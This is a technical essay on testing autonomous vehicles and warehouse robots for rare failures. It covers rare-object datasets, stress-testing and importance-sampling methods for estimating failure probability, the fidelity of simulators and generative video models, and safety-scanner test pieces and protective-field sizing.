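Four attributes form six pairs, and each pair of attributes has nine pairs of values, which makes 54 value pairs. Each test contains six of them, so the nine tests cover each value pair exactly once. The reduction in the number of tests grows quickly with more attributes. Thirteen attributes with three values each have almost 1.6 million combinations, but 15 tests can cover every value pair.

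Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions together. The table includes a ladder at night, a ladder on a wet road, and a wet road at night, but no test combines all three. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Covering them all takes 27 tests, still a third of the 81 needed to cover every combination.

Combinatorial testing comes from software engineering, where many faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. This is less clear for learned detectors, which may fail because of a particular mixture of shape, background and light. Running each combination once also gives very little information about how often a detector fails, since even nine independent results without a miss rule out only miss probabilities above 28%.

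Covering every item on a list also doesn't show what the list is missing. The four attributes above don't include the ladder's material, and the values don't include a sheet of clear plastic. Two ladders that are each 40% hidden can look very different if one shows its rungs and the other only the ends of its rails. Patel and colleagues note that earlier work on combinatorial testing of driving scenarios also depended on expert knowledge.

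Practical limits can shape a catalogue of scenarios. For the simulation dataset described in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators collected about 80 types of unusual scenario from their own driving experience. They then removed those that were hard to reproduce in their simulator, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. More than 50 types remained, mostly about how other road users behave, so a car could pass them all without encountering an object such as a ladder in its lane.

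### Results on the rare-object datasets

The CODA dataset contains 1,500 driving scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, with 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Li and colleagues measured recall, averaged over required overlaps of 50% to 95% between the predicted and true boxes. The best detector scored 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on the kind of driving images it was trained on. When only 50% overlap was required, its recall on CODA was 23.2%, so part of the low score comes from boxes that were roughly in the right place but not accurate enough. A car that only has to brake could still use many of these boxes.

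More than 90% of the objects in CODA fall outside common classes such as cars and pedestrians. Most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are not unusual on the road but have no class in many detectors. CODA is therefore better evidence about objects missing from training labels than about objects that drivers seldom meet. A detector designed to flag unknown objects scored 8.3%, only slightly more than the 6.8% scored by the conventional detector it was based on.

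In *PeSOTIF*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) started from an analysis of triggering conditions and collected 1,126 images to match. One part of the dataset contains difficult surroundings, such as rain or glare, and the other contains common objects and uncommon ones, such as an overturned truck.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used these images to compare ten general-purpose models from late 2025 or earlier with two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4. Gemini 3 had the highest mAP@50, at 69.5%, and also led on the part with common and uncommon objects. On the strict version of mAP, RT-DETRv4 was slightly ahead, with 42.0% against 40.7%.

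Gemini's lead depended on rulers that Zhou and colleagues had drawn along two edges of each image to help the models specify positions. Without the rulers, Gemini's mAP@50 fell to 52.5%, and RT-DETRv4 beat every general-purpose model. The instructions also allowed only eleven classes, from cars to traffic cones. A model could correctly label an overturned truck as a truck, but it would have no correct label for a mattress, so the test covers unusual examples of familiar classes better than unfamiliar objects.

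The ranking also changed with the kind of disturbance. Gemini had the highest mAP@50 in naturally bad conditions, but the older YOLOv5 led on images with artificial disturbances such as added glare. A tester who used only artificial disturbances could therefore have chosen a different detector, which is a reason to check simulated conditions against real ones.

WOD-E2E tests driving models in difficult situations. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, about 22 hours in total, although Xu and colleagues give 12. Experts rated three possible paths for the car at a critical moment in each segment, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model proposes its own path and receives the rating of the path it resembles, minus deductions for deviating from that path. The best of the published methods that Xu and colleagues compare scored 7.986.

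That score can't be converted into a failure rate, because a path unlike any of the rated ones still gets 4 points. An average of 8 could mean that every path earned 8, or that two-thirds earned 10 and one-third got the minimum. A poor path also may not be caused by a perception error, since a model can recognise the ladder and still choose the wrong way around it.

The newer nuReasoning is larger, with 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from cities including Las Vegas and Boston. Huang and colleagues report that training on it improved models' answers to driving questions and the paths they planned. About 81% of the clips are moderately difficult, with a score of 5 or 6, and only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. Even if a system handled all 80 correctly and the clips were independent, this would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure probability above 3.7% in the most extreme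 situations.

*SinD 2.0* (2026) covers signalised intersections filmed by drone in several cities. Its labels link events to triggering conditions such as a blocked view. Drone footage can show a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from an approaching car. It could therefore help estimate how often people are hidden, but it can't show whether the car's camera would detect them.

### Whether a difficult test set can give a failure rate

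A detector that finds 12.8% of the objects in CODA doesn't miss 87% of the objects on an ordinary drive. CODA leaves out nearly everything that is easy to detect. To calculate an overall miss probability p, a tester also needs the share w of encounters that are as difficult as those in the test set, and the miss probability in all the others:

p = w × p(difficult) + (1 − w) × p(rest).

The datasets can at best supply p(difficult). Huang and colleagues state that their difficulty levels are "not the natural frequency of events in routine driving". The share w also differs between places, so a figure from Las Vegas may be wrong for Boston.

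Even p(difficult) can be wrong if a detector helped to select the test set. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 100 out of 1,000 objects, with 10 objects missed by both. If a developer builds a test set from A's 100 misses, A misses 100% of it and B only 10%, although they are equally good. Any new detector that resembles A also looks worse than it is. Li and colleagues used a detector to filter the largest part of CODA and selected the rest by hand. The best detector's average recall was 10.2% on the filtered part, compared with 12.8% overall. The filter may explain some of this difference, but the filtered part also comes entirely from China and contains different objects.

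Selecting only clips in which the car reacted makes its perception system appear never to miss anything. People have to select the encounters without knowing whether the system under test detected the object.

A developer who keeps the complete log can still use a difficult set to estimate the overall miss rate. Say an independent camera has recorded a million encounters. A filter selects 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 300 are difficult. The detector missed the object in 60 of those 300. Reviewers then check a random sample of 3,000 of the remaining encounters and find no misses. The zero-failure formula puts the miss probability in the remainder at no more than about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The whole log therefore contains at least 60 misses and at most about 1,060, or roughly 1 in 940 encounters.

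Almost all the uncertainty comes from the encounters the filter rejected. Testing the detector on harder scenes would barely reduce it, but checking 30,000 of the rejected encounters without finding a miss would lower the upper limit to about 160.

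## Searching simulations for rare failures

A tester can use a simulator to put a rare object, such as a ladder, in front of a car, hide part of it, dim the light and repeat the encounter thousands of times without endangering anyone or waiting for one to appear in a log. But random simulation is slow when failures are rare. If a detector fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the tester learns little from the other 9,999. Developers therefore use algorithms that steer the simulation towards failures.

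Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, distinguish three tasks for algorithms that search simulations for failures: finding any failure, finding the failure most likely in operation, and estimating the probability of failure. A single failure can justify a repair, however the tester found it. A claim such as "fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 encounters" requires an estimate of the failure probability, which the number of failures found by a search doesn't provide.

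People sometimes confuse the failure rate in a search with the failure rate in real use. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, trained a simulated pedestrian to provoke failures in a car's collision-avoidance system at a crossing. The pedestrian moves at random at first and gets better at causing failures over as many as 10,000 episodes. They then calculate the probability that the car meets its specification by dividing successful scenarios by the total. Suppose 2% of the first 5,000 episodes fail and 60% of the last 5,000. The car's success rate is then 98% if the tester stops halfway and 69% at the end, although the car hasn't changed. Neither figure is its success rate at a real crossing. Even the random phase is unrealistic, because the pedestrian can move at any speed up to 10 metres per second,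 which is a sprinter's pace.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search can almost always make a simulated car crash, for example by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment. Such a crash teaches the developer little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Take a simulated robot that approaches a worker in a dusty aisle:

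1. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance for the next tenth of a second, such as which laser echoes the dust blocks.
2. The simulator applies it, the robot's own software reacts, and everything moves on by one step.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the robot has hit the worker.
4. The algorithm receives the logarithm of the probability as its reward, and a large penalty if the run ends without a collision.
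5. It starts again, and over thousands of runs it concentrates on the openings that have earned the highest rewards.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the run with the highest total is the most likely path to a collision. Ten mildly unusual disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001. Nine ordinary disturbances at 0.9 each and one rare one at 0.01, a dense puff of dust at the worst moment, have a joint probability of about 0.004. The algorithm would therefore rank the second path higher.

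The algorithm only has to control the simulator's random numbers, so it can be used without knowing how the robot's software works. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system to search for the most likely near-collisions in the air. They also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for failures that occur in one but not the other. This would be useful after a developer has retrained a detector, because it searches directly for cases the old detector handled but the new one fails on.

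Lee and colleagues acknowledge that failures may exist even if a search finds none. Finding a failure also doesn't tell us the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of 1 in a million, and 10,000 others average 1 in 10 million each. Together they have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so repairing the most likely one removes about a thousandth of the risk.

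Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied the method to perception. They took 123 clear-weather recordings from nuScenes, the driving dataset that Patel and Jung also used, and added simulated rain to the laser scans. The software under test detected vehicles, tracked them and predicted their paths. They defined a failure as a lost track, a position error of more than 2 metres, or a predicted path that ended more than 15 metres from the true one.

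| Simulated rain | Failures found with random rain | Failures found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 mm per hour | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 20 to 40 mm per hour | 25.1% | 51.2% |

These percentages measure how often the search found a failure, so they don't mean that the software fails on half of all drives in heavy rain. An older method, which removes the laser points that matter most to the detector, found failures in 69.1% of cases, but it made much larger local changes to the data. In a separate demonstration on one hand-picked vehicle, the search removed 15 points from the vehicle's front. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading then changed by almost 180 degrees, and the software predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. A test that only checked whether the detector had found the vehicle would have missed this error, as it would have missed the fault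 in Uber's tracking software.

### Searching with a surrogate

If a few numbers describe the whole encounter, a tester can use a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts where the system will fail. Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted failure probability for every condition and an uncertainty that grows with the distance from conditions already tested. They test a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera, and a failure is a missed runway. Two numbers describe each approach: the glide slope angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. In each round, the algorithm

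1. picks a condition where the surrogate is very uncertain, favouring conditions that are common in operation;
2. picks a condition on the predicted boundary between success and failure, again favouring common ones in the early rounds;
3. draws a condition at random from the predicted failure region, so that common ones come up more often; and
4. has a flight simulator render these three conditions, runs the real detector on the images and refits the surrogate to all the results so far.

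Thirty rounds take only 90 images. If the same condition always gives the same result, Moss and colleagues then estimate the failure probability from the surrogate alone. They evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 conditions and weight each prediction by how common the condition is in operation. This is fast, but all 250,000 values are predictions. If the surrogate fails to predict a small patch of failures, the estimate will omit it, even on a finer grid. By 2023 the method already supplemented the evidence for certifying the learned components of an autonomous cargo aircraft in the United States.

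### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses only results from the system itself and corrects for the fact that the tester looked for trouble. Let x be a test condition, such as a particular combination of distance, light and clothing, and let p(x) be its probability density in operation. The tester draws conditions from another distribution q(x), the proposal, which favours dangerous ones. Write 1[failure at x] for a quantity that is 1 if the system fails at x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability P is its average over operation, and multiplying and dividing by q turns this into an average over the proposal:

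P = ∫ 1[failure at x] · p(x) dx = ∫ 1[failure at x] · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

A tester who draws N conditions from q can therefore estimate P with

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[failure at xᵢ] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the proposal produces a condition fifty times as often as it occurs in operation, a failure under that condition counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal has some chance of producing every failure that could occur in operation.

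Suppose the probability of failure per run, P, is 1 in 10,000 and the tester wants to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value. With N ordinary random runs, the relative standard error is √[(1 − P)/(N × P)], so the tester needs about a million runs, which will contain about 100 failures.

An ideal proposal distribution would draw half its runs from the failure region, in the same proportions as in operation, and half from everything else. Failures then make up half of the runs instead of 1 in 10,000, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Each run contributes either 0.0002 or 0, with equal probability. The mean and standard deviation are therefore both 0.0001, and the relative standard error after N runs is 1/√N, so 100 runs are enough to bring it down to 10%.

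Nobody can build this proposal exactly, because the weight of 0.0002 depends on P, which the tester is trying to estimate. In practice, the tester draws half the runs from a region whose probability in operation is easy to calculate, such as a box of distances and light levels around the failures found so far. If the box has a probability of 0.0004 and contains all the failures, a quarter of the runs drawn from it fail, each with a weight of 0.0008.

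| Where the runs come from | Weight of each failure | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating distribution | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Ideal half-and-half proposal | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Half from a box four times as probable as the failures | 0.0008 | about 700 |

The runs spent on finding the box come on top, but the saving is still enormous.

Vehicle researchers have reported reductions in testing on this scale for some years. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, explains that the team removed the long stretches of uneventful driving from the training data, the remedy Liu and Feng propose for the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without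 biasing the result. They also tested a real car on a track among simulated vehicles. Simulated vehicles reflect no light, so such a test has to bypass or imitate the car's sensors. It can show how the car responds to a reckless driver, but it's weak evidence about whether the car would detect an unusual vehicle.

### When the search overlooks a failure region

Suppose the same P of 0.0001 comes from two separate regions. Workers in dark coats in dim light account for 0.00002, and workers in silvered suits in low sun account for 0.00008. The search finds only the dark-coat region, and the tester builds the ideal half-and-half proposal around it.

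If the other half of the runs never includes silvered suits, the estimate settles at 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. After 1,000 runs its standard error is about 3%, so the estimate looks very accurate.

If the other half consists of ordinary random runs, the proposal covers the silvered suits. But 500 ordinary runs have only a 4% chance of including a failure of that kind, so the tester will most likely report 0.00002 again. If one such failure does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate by 0.002, to some twenty times the true value. The estimates would average 0.0001 over many test campaigns, but the tester runs only one.

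A common way to build a proposal distribution is to shift the operating distribution towards the failures. In *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Hansen, Wrage and colleagues note that this is ineffective when the failures lie in separate regions. This should be expected with rare objects, because a detector fails on a silvered suit and a dark coat for different reasons.

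Importance sampling is also harder to use for long encounters. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that existing methods don't scale to systems that make many decisions in a row in a large range of situations. If a tester biases every step of a run, the run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step's weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the product over 100 independent steps has a variance of 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or nearly 14,000, so a handful of runs with huge weights determine the estimate.

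### An upper bound on the failure probability

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) take a set of initial conditions that is safe according to a simplified model and check it in a more realistic simulation. The researchers are from the University of California, Berkeley, and the assurance company DNV. They calculate an upper bound that holds even if the search missed a region.

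A Gaussian process first learns roughly where the failures are, and the team draws a simple geometric shape around them. The tests then come from what they call a defensive mixture. A share α of the runs starts inside the shape, and the rest follow the operating distribution. Since q(x) is then at least (1 − α) × p(x) everywhere, no weight can exceed

W = 1/(1 − α).

This cap makes it possible to calculate a bound. Let Z̄ be the importance-sampling estimate, V the sample variance of the weighted results, and β the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the failure probability is no higher than

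Z̄ + √[2V ln(2/β)/N] + 7W ln(2/β)/[3(N − 1)].

The middle term allows for scatter in the results, and the last for rare, heavily weighted failures that the tests may have missed, such as those involving the silvered suits.

In the first example, a car with cruise control has to brake behind another car. The simplified model assumed that it could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulation allowed only 3, so some supposedly safe combinations of speed and distance ended in a collision. The failure probability, estimated from a hundred million random runs, was 0.845%. Ten times as many runs reduced the gap between the new bound and this value about tenfold, compared with about threefold for a bound from ordinary random runs. The choice of α made little difference. The faster rate can't continue indefinitely, because the mixture always includes some harmless runs, which keep the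 variance above zero.

The second example is a simulated four-rotor drone with 12 state variables, which has to stay within a range of heights for five seconds. The Gaussian process didn't capture all the failures in this case. With a million runs, α at 0.15 and β at one in a million, the bound was 1.38%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs gave a bound of 1.43%. The actual value, estimated from a hundred million runs, was about 1.37%. The new bound is clearly closer, but the difference is too small to change most people's decisions about a drone.

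Both failure probabilities are around 1%, a hundred times higher than in the example where P is 1 in 10,000. The formula is much less helpful in that example. With α at 0.5 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 17% after the 100 ideal runs that estimate P to within a standard error of 10%. To show that P is below 2 in 10,000, the tester needs about 173,000 runs with these settings and at least 86,000 whatever the value of α. Ordinary random sampling would typically need only about 60,000. Even with no failures, the last term is nearly three times the zero-failure bound for the same number of ordinary runs. The weakness lies in this particular inequality, and a better one may need fewer runs. For now, the method is mainly useful when failures are fairly common or the tester wants a bound very close to the true value.

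Dietrich and colleagues assume that the tester can calculate the densities p(x) and q(x) and that the operating distribution lies entirely within the candidate set. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* adds that the simulator must reflect the real system well enough and that the operating distribution must be appropriate. Engineers can check both of these conditions fairly well for a car and its distance to the car ahead, but both are much harder to defend for perception systems.

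### What a simulated sensor has to reproduce

A simulator can test braking with only the positions and speeds of the two cars, but to test a detector it has to produce the image or laser scan that the real sensor would have recorded. For a camera, this requires modeling the lens, the exposure and the noise in each pixel. For a laser scanner, it requires modeling how strongly every surface reflects the beam at every angle.

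One wrong reflectance value can make a simulation miss a collision. The scanner in the earlier example detects a black coat, which reflects 2% of the light, only up to about 4.7 metres away. If nobody has measured the coat and the simulator uses the 10% reflectance of another dark cloth, the simulated scanner detects it up to 10.6 metres away. A driverless truck that needs 6 metres to stop would then pass the simulated test but hit a real person wearing the coat. The coat's colour is a poor guide to its reflectance because most laser scanners use infrared light, and black fabrics can reflect a lot of it or very little.

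Shiny and transparent materials are even harder to simulate. A simulator that treats shrink wrap as a matt surface never produces the false distances that Aptiv describes. Engineers can measure cartons, floors and ordinary work clothes and adjust the simulator to match, but they are least likely to have measured the rare materials. A search may then find errors in the simulator and miss dangerous conditions that it renders as harmless.

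The best way to check a simulator is to compare its results with real ones, encounter by encounter. Suppose a tester stages 1,000 encounters in a real aisle and recreates each one in the simulator, and the detector misses the object in 20 real encounters and 20 simulated ones. If 18 of the simulated misses match real ones, the simulator is good at predicting which encounters the detector will miss. If none match, the equal miss rates are a coincidence, and developers who searched the simulator for failures would end up working on the wrong conditions. Automated physical test cells can make these comparisons cheaper.

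### Rendered scenes and altered recordings

Computer-rendered scenes give the tester the most control. Every parameter in a logical scenario can become a setting, and the software stores each object's exact position, so nobody has to label anything. But a rendered sensor reading is only as accurate as the models of shapes, materials and light used to produce it. The runway detector of Moss and colleagues processes images from the flight simulator X-Plane, so their method estimates how often the detector misses rendered runways. To apply that estimate to real runways, the developer would have to show that the detector misses real and rendered runways under the same conditions.

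Warehouse operators can already buy this kind of simulation. Parallel Domain's *Warehouse floors are too chaotic to test autonomous systems* lists fallen pallets, reflective surfaces and transparent packaging among the difficult cases the company's software can test. These are the right cases, but the page is advertising and doesn't compare simulated misses with real ones.

A tester can also start from a real recording and add something to it. The background, the clutter and most of the sensor noise are then real, and only the addition depends on a model. *How Do We Fail?* simulates rain this way. The software uses the physics of light scattering to remove some laser points, shift others and add reflections from raindrops. Reflection of the beam off a wet road is a separate effect. The results compare the search with random simulated rain, so they are evidence that the search works. Determining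 whether real rain of the same intensity causes the same failures would require recordings of the same kinds of scene in real rain.

Inserting a solid object takes more work. A ladder pasted into a laser scan has to hide whatever is behind it, and one pasted into a photograph needs a plausible shadow. If the edges look artificial, the detector may respond to them instead of the ladder, making the ladder easier or harder to detect than a real one.

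A recording also covers only the route the vehicle took. If the software under test brakes earlier or swerves, the test needs sensor views that the recording doesn't contain. Developers can render new views from a 3D reconstruction of the recording, but Waymo (2026) reports that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the original. An evasive manoeuvre around a rare object is likely to depart that far.

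### Generative video models

A generative video model has learned from huge numbers of videos how scenes usually look and change, and it can continue a scene frame by frame in response to the vehicle's actions. A tester can ask for a ladder in words instead of building a 3D model of one.

Waymo introduced such a model for its robotaxis in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and laser scans. Waymo's engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, the weather or the objects in the scene, and can convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations. The published examples include an elephant, a tornado, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and a malfunctioning truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

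Waymo says it can now explore situations its cars have never observed, but those are also the situations in which the results are hardest to check. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no laser measurements, and learned to produce them through additional training. For an object the cars have never scanned, the model has to generalise from the objects they have. Laser measurements are difficult to simulate for a silver rescue blanket, though probably not for an elephant's skin. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

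One of Waymo's example simulations was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Two months later, one of its cars slowed down for a flooded road in San Antonio but kept driving. Waymo doesn't state how its software behaved in the simulated flood, or whether it had simulated floods on faster roads, so the incident isn't evidence that the simulation was wrong. But being able to simulate a condition isn't enough to make a car safe in it.

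The evidence is better for robot arms. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) compared a video model's results with those of more than 1,600 real trials. They trained Google's Veo 2 further on robot data to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show, given the current images and the planned movements. They then used it to test eight versions of the robot's control software on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. People watched each 8-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

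In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the eight versions of the software accurately. The simulated success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were always lower. To test unfamiliar scenes, the team edited the first image, then recreated the edited scene on a real table. They changed the background, added a small or large soft toy, or gave the robot a new object to handle. For the best version, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce the success rate least and the new object would reduce it most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, but it was based on only a handful of points. With a new object, every version did badly, and the simulation was less useful for telling them apart.

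The team also searched for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes with a hazard, using another model to filter out unsuitable ones, and simulating the robot's behaviour in the rest with the video model. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block next to it, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same. This is the most direct evidence here that a simulated failure can predict a real one, and it supports using video models to find failures. It doesn't show what share of simulated failures are real, or how many real ones the simulation misses.

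These results don't provide a usable miss rate. The simulated success rates were too low, and a tester can't just correct for the difference, because it could be larger, smaller or reversed for an object that neither the robot nor the video model has encountered. Choromanski and colleagues also found that the video model simulates the robot's contact with small objects poorly. In one video, an object appears out of nowhere. If a video model can add an object, it may also turn an unusual one into something more common, and the simulated detector could then pass without being tested on the unusual object. Someone would have to check that the video still shows the object the tester requested.

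### What a search can't include

Even a perfect sensor simulation covers only the conditions someone has described. The runway search varied the glide slope and the distance, so rendering more images would not have revealed that the detector fails when snow covers the runway markings. A video model is less limited because it may add details nobody requested. But a tester still has to think of silvered suits to request them, and no one knows how often the details the model adds on its own occur in a particular warehouse.

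Importance sampling also needs p(x), which is often a guess for rare conditions. For the runway, Moss and colleagues assumed a bell curve centered on a glide slope of 3 degrees and suggested that historical flight data could improve this assumption. A warehouse has no comparable records of how often silvered suits appear. If p(x) is ten times too low for the conditions that cause most failures, the estimated failure rate will also be about ten times too low, and the standard error will not reflect this error.

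The frequency of a combination of conditions is particularly easy to get wrong. Suppose 5% of workers wear dark coats, 2% of encounters happen in dim light, and in 1% the person is crouching. Multiplying these rates puts all three together in 1 encounter in 100,000. But if the light is dim mainly on winter nights, when half the workers wear dark coats, the true figure is 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling helps when p(x) is uncertain because the tester can recalculate the estimate for a different distribution without rerunning the simulations. Only the weights depend on p(x). A manufacturer could run one test campaign and calculate a separate estimate for each warehouse, or check how much the estimate changes if dark coats are ten times as common. This works as long as the original runs include enough of the conditions that matter at the new site.

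Recalculating the weights cannot account for conditions that were never simulated. In the warehouse log from the Good–Turing example, about 0.4% of encounters were with a type of object that nobody had recorded before. Suppose the simulations cover every familiar type and give a miss probability of 1 in 10,000. If the detector misses only 1 in 20 of the new objects, they add about 2 misses per 10,000 encounters, twice as many as the simulations predict for familiar objects.

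## Standard test objects and safety-rated sensors in factories and warehouses

Industrial safety engineers have long avoided much of the problem of unlisted objects by using sensors that don't have to recognise what they detect. The safety laser scanner on a driverless truck, for example, has to stop the truck when something solid enters a zone around it. Testers check this with a test piece, usually a plain black cylinder, which should be at least as hard to detect as the body part it stands for. A scanner that detects the cylinder should also detect a worker's leg, whatever the worker is wearing.

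This works because engineers can rank most objects by how hard they are for a scanner to detect, so a tester only needs to try the hardest ones. Whether a matt, opaque object returns a usable echo depends mainly on its width and how much of the scanner's infrared light it reflects. If a scanner detects a cylinder 70 millimetres wide that reflects 2% of the light, it should also detect any wider, more reflective matt object in the same place, including a kneeling worker, someone in a yellow vest or a kind of crate that nobody has photographed.

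### The test pieces

The main standard for safety laser scanners is IEC 61496-3. Its current edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines detection capability as the "ability to detect the specified test pieces in the specified detection zone". For a scanner that sweeps a single plane, the test piece is a cylinder whose diameter is the scanner's minimum detectable object size. The standard applies to sizes from 30 to 200 millimetres and doesn't cover complex classification of the detected object.

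Two other standards cover the whole vehicle. The international standard, ISO 3691-4, sets performance levels for functions such as detecting people and braking, according to *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) by the safety-equipment maker Pilz. Its American counterpart is ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, now in its 2024 edition (ANSI, *Safety Standard for Driverless, Automatic Guided Industrial Vehicles*, 2024). *Time of Flight Sensors Experiments Towards Vehicle Safety Standard Advancements*, by Bostelman and Shackleford of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the 2005 edition and proposes additions.

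| Source | Test piece | Surface | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61496-3, earlier edition | Cylinder 30 to 200 mm in diameter, at least 200 mm long | Reflects 1.6% to 2.0% | In the detection zone |
| ISO 3691-4 | Cylinders of 200 × 600 mm and 70 × 400 mm | Reflects 2% to 6% | Lying and upright in the vehicle's path |
| B56.5, 2005 edition | Cylinders of 200 × 600 mm and 70 × 400 mm | Not specified | Lying at any angle, and upright, in the path |
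| NIST's proposal for B56.5 | The same two cylinders and a flat plate 500 mm square | At most 6% for optical sensors, highly reflective for ultrasound | Plate upright, facing the vehicle and turned by 45 degrees |

The upright cylinder is about as thick as a slim lower leg, and the larger cylinder represents a body on the floor. The reflectance figures for the first two standards come from Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page for black test pieces. In 2010, the B56.5 committee accepted NIST's suggestion of a new test piece and coatings. Later descriptions of the standard include a flat plate.

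By the square-root rule for range, a scanner that detects a cylinder with 6% reflectance up to 8 metres away detects one with 1.8% reflectance only up to about 4.4 metres. A truck that needs 5 metres to stop could therefore pass a test that uses the 6% cylinder but fail if the test used the 1.8% cylinder.

IEC 61496-3 also includes tests with incandescent light, background reflections, temperature changes and interference from a second device of the same design. The standard still needs a list of disturbances, but there are far fewer of those than objects in a warehouse.

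The standard also sets a minimum probability of detection, and an annex shows how this affects devices that react only after several measurements in a row. Suppose a scanner needs ten detections in a row and may fail to react to the test cylinder at most once in a million attempts. If the measurements are independent, each one may miss the cylinder at most about once in 10 million. Engineers can require this reliability for a black cylinder in a known position, but the unusual worker in the earlier example was missing from most camera frames.

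### Sizing the protective field

The zone in which a detected object stops the vehicle is called the protective field. IEC 61496-3 doesn't specify its dimensions, because they depend on the vehicle. The field has to be long enough for the truck to stop before it reaches someone at the far edge. If the truck travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration a, the length is

L = v × t + v² / (2a) + Z,

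where Z is a margin for measurement error, worn brakes and the gap that should remain at the end. The reaction time includes the scanner, the controller and the brakes.

Take an invented truck with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a margin of 0.3 metres:

| Speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.13 m | 0.63 m |
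| 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.50 m | 1.20 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.13 m | 2.03 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 2.00 m | 3.10 m |

The field must also be somewhat wider than the truck and its load. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, trucks usually switch to a longer field when they speed up. Using the longest field all the time would be safe but impractical, since the truck would stop for every rack it passed or turned towards.

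If one of these values is wrong, the truck can hit a person even when the scanner detects them correctly. If a heavy load reduces the deceleration to 0.7 metres per second squared, the truck needs 2.21 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. With the 2.03-metre field, it hits the person at about 0.5 metres per second, although the scanner met its specification. The installer therefore has to measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load and on the most slippery floor the site allows.

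The formula also assumes that the person stands still. If someone walks towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second without noticing it, they collide about 0.7 seconds after the person enters the field, when the truck is still travelling at 1.2 metres per second. People can also step into the field from the side, much closer to the truck than the field's far edge. *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) explains that B56.5 has an exception for objects that suddenly appear within the stopping distance.

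They examined this exception with a vehicle whose protective field was 2 metres long and 0.8 metres wide. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle coasted to a stop about 0.3 metres from a stationary test piece, using about 1.7 metres of the field. They then pushed the 70 mm cylinder into the path when the vehicle was 1 metre away. The vehicle couldn't stop in time, but controlled braking shortened its average deceleration distance to 0.23 metres, from 0.72 metres when it coasted. The difference was smaller at a higher speed. They recommended that B56.5 require manufacturers to show that the vehicle at least slows to a safe level of energy in such cases.

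### What the cylinders don't stand for

A passed test shows that the sensor detects objects like the test piece in the positions tested. If the test included the whole vehicle, it also shows that the vehicle stops in time. The test piece does not represent real objects that are outside the scanning plane or reflect light differently from a matt cylinder.

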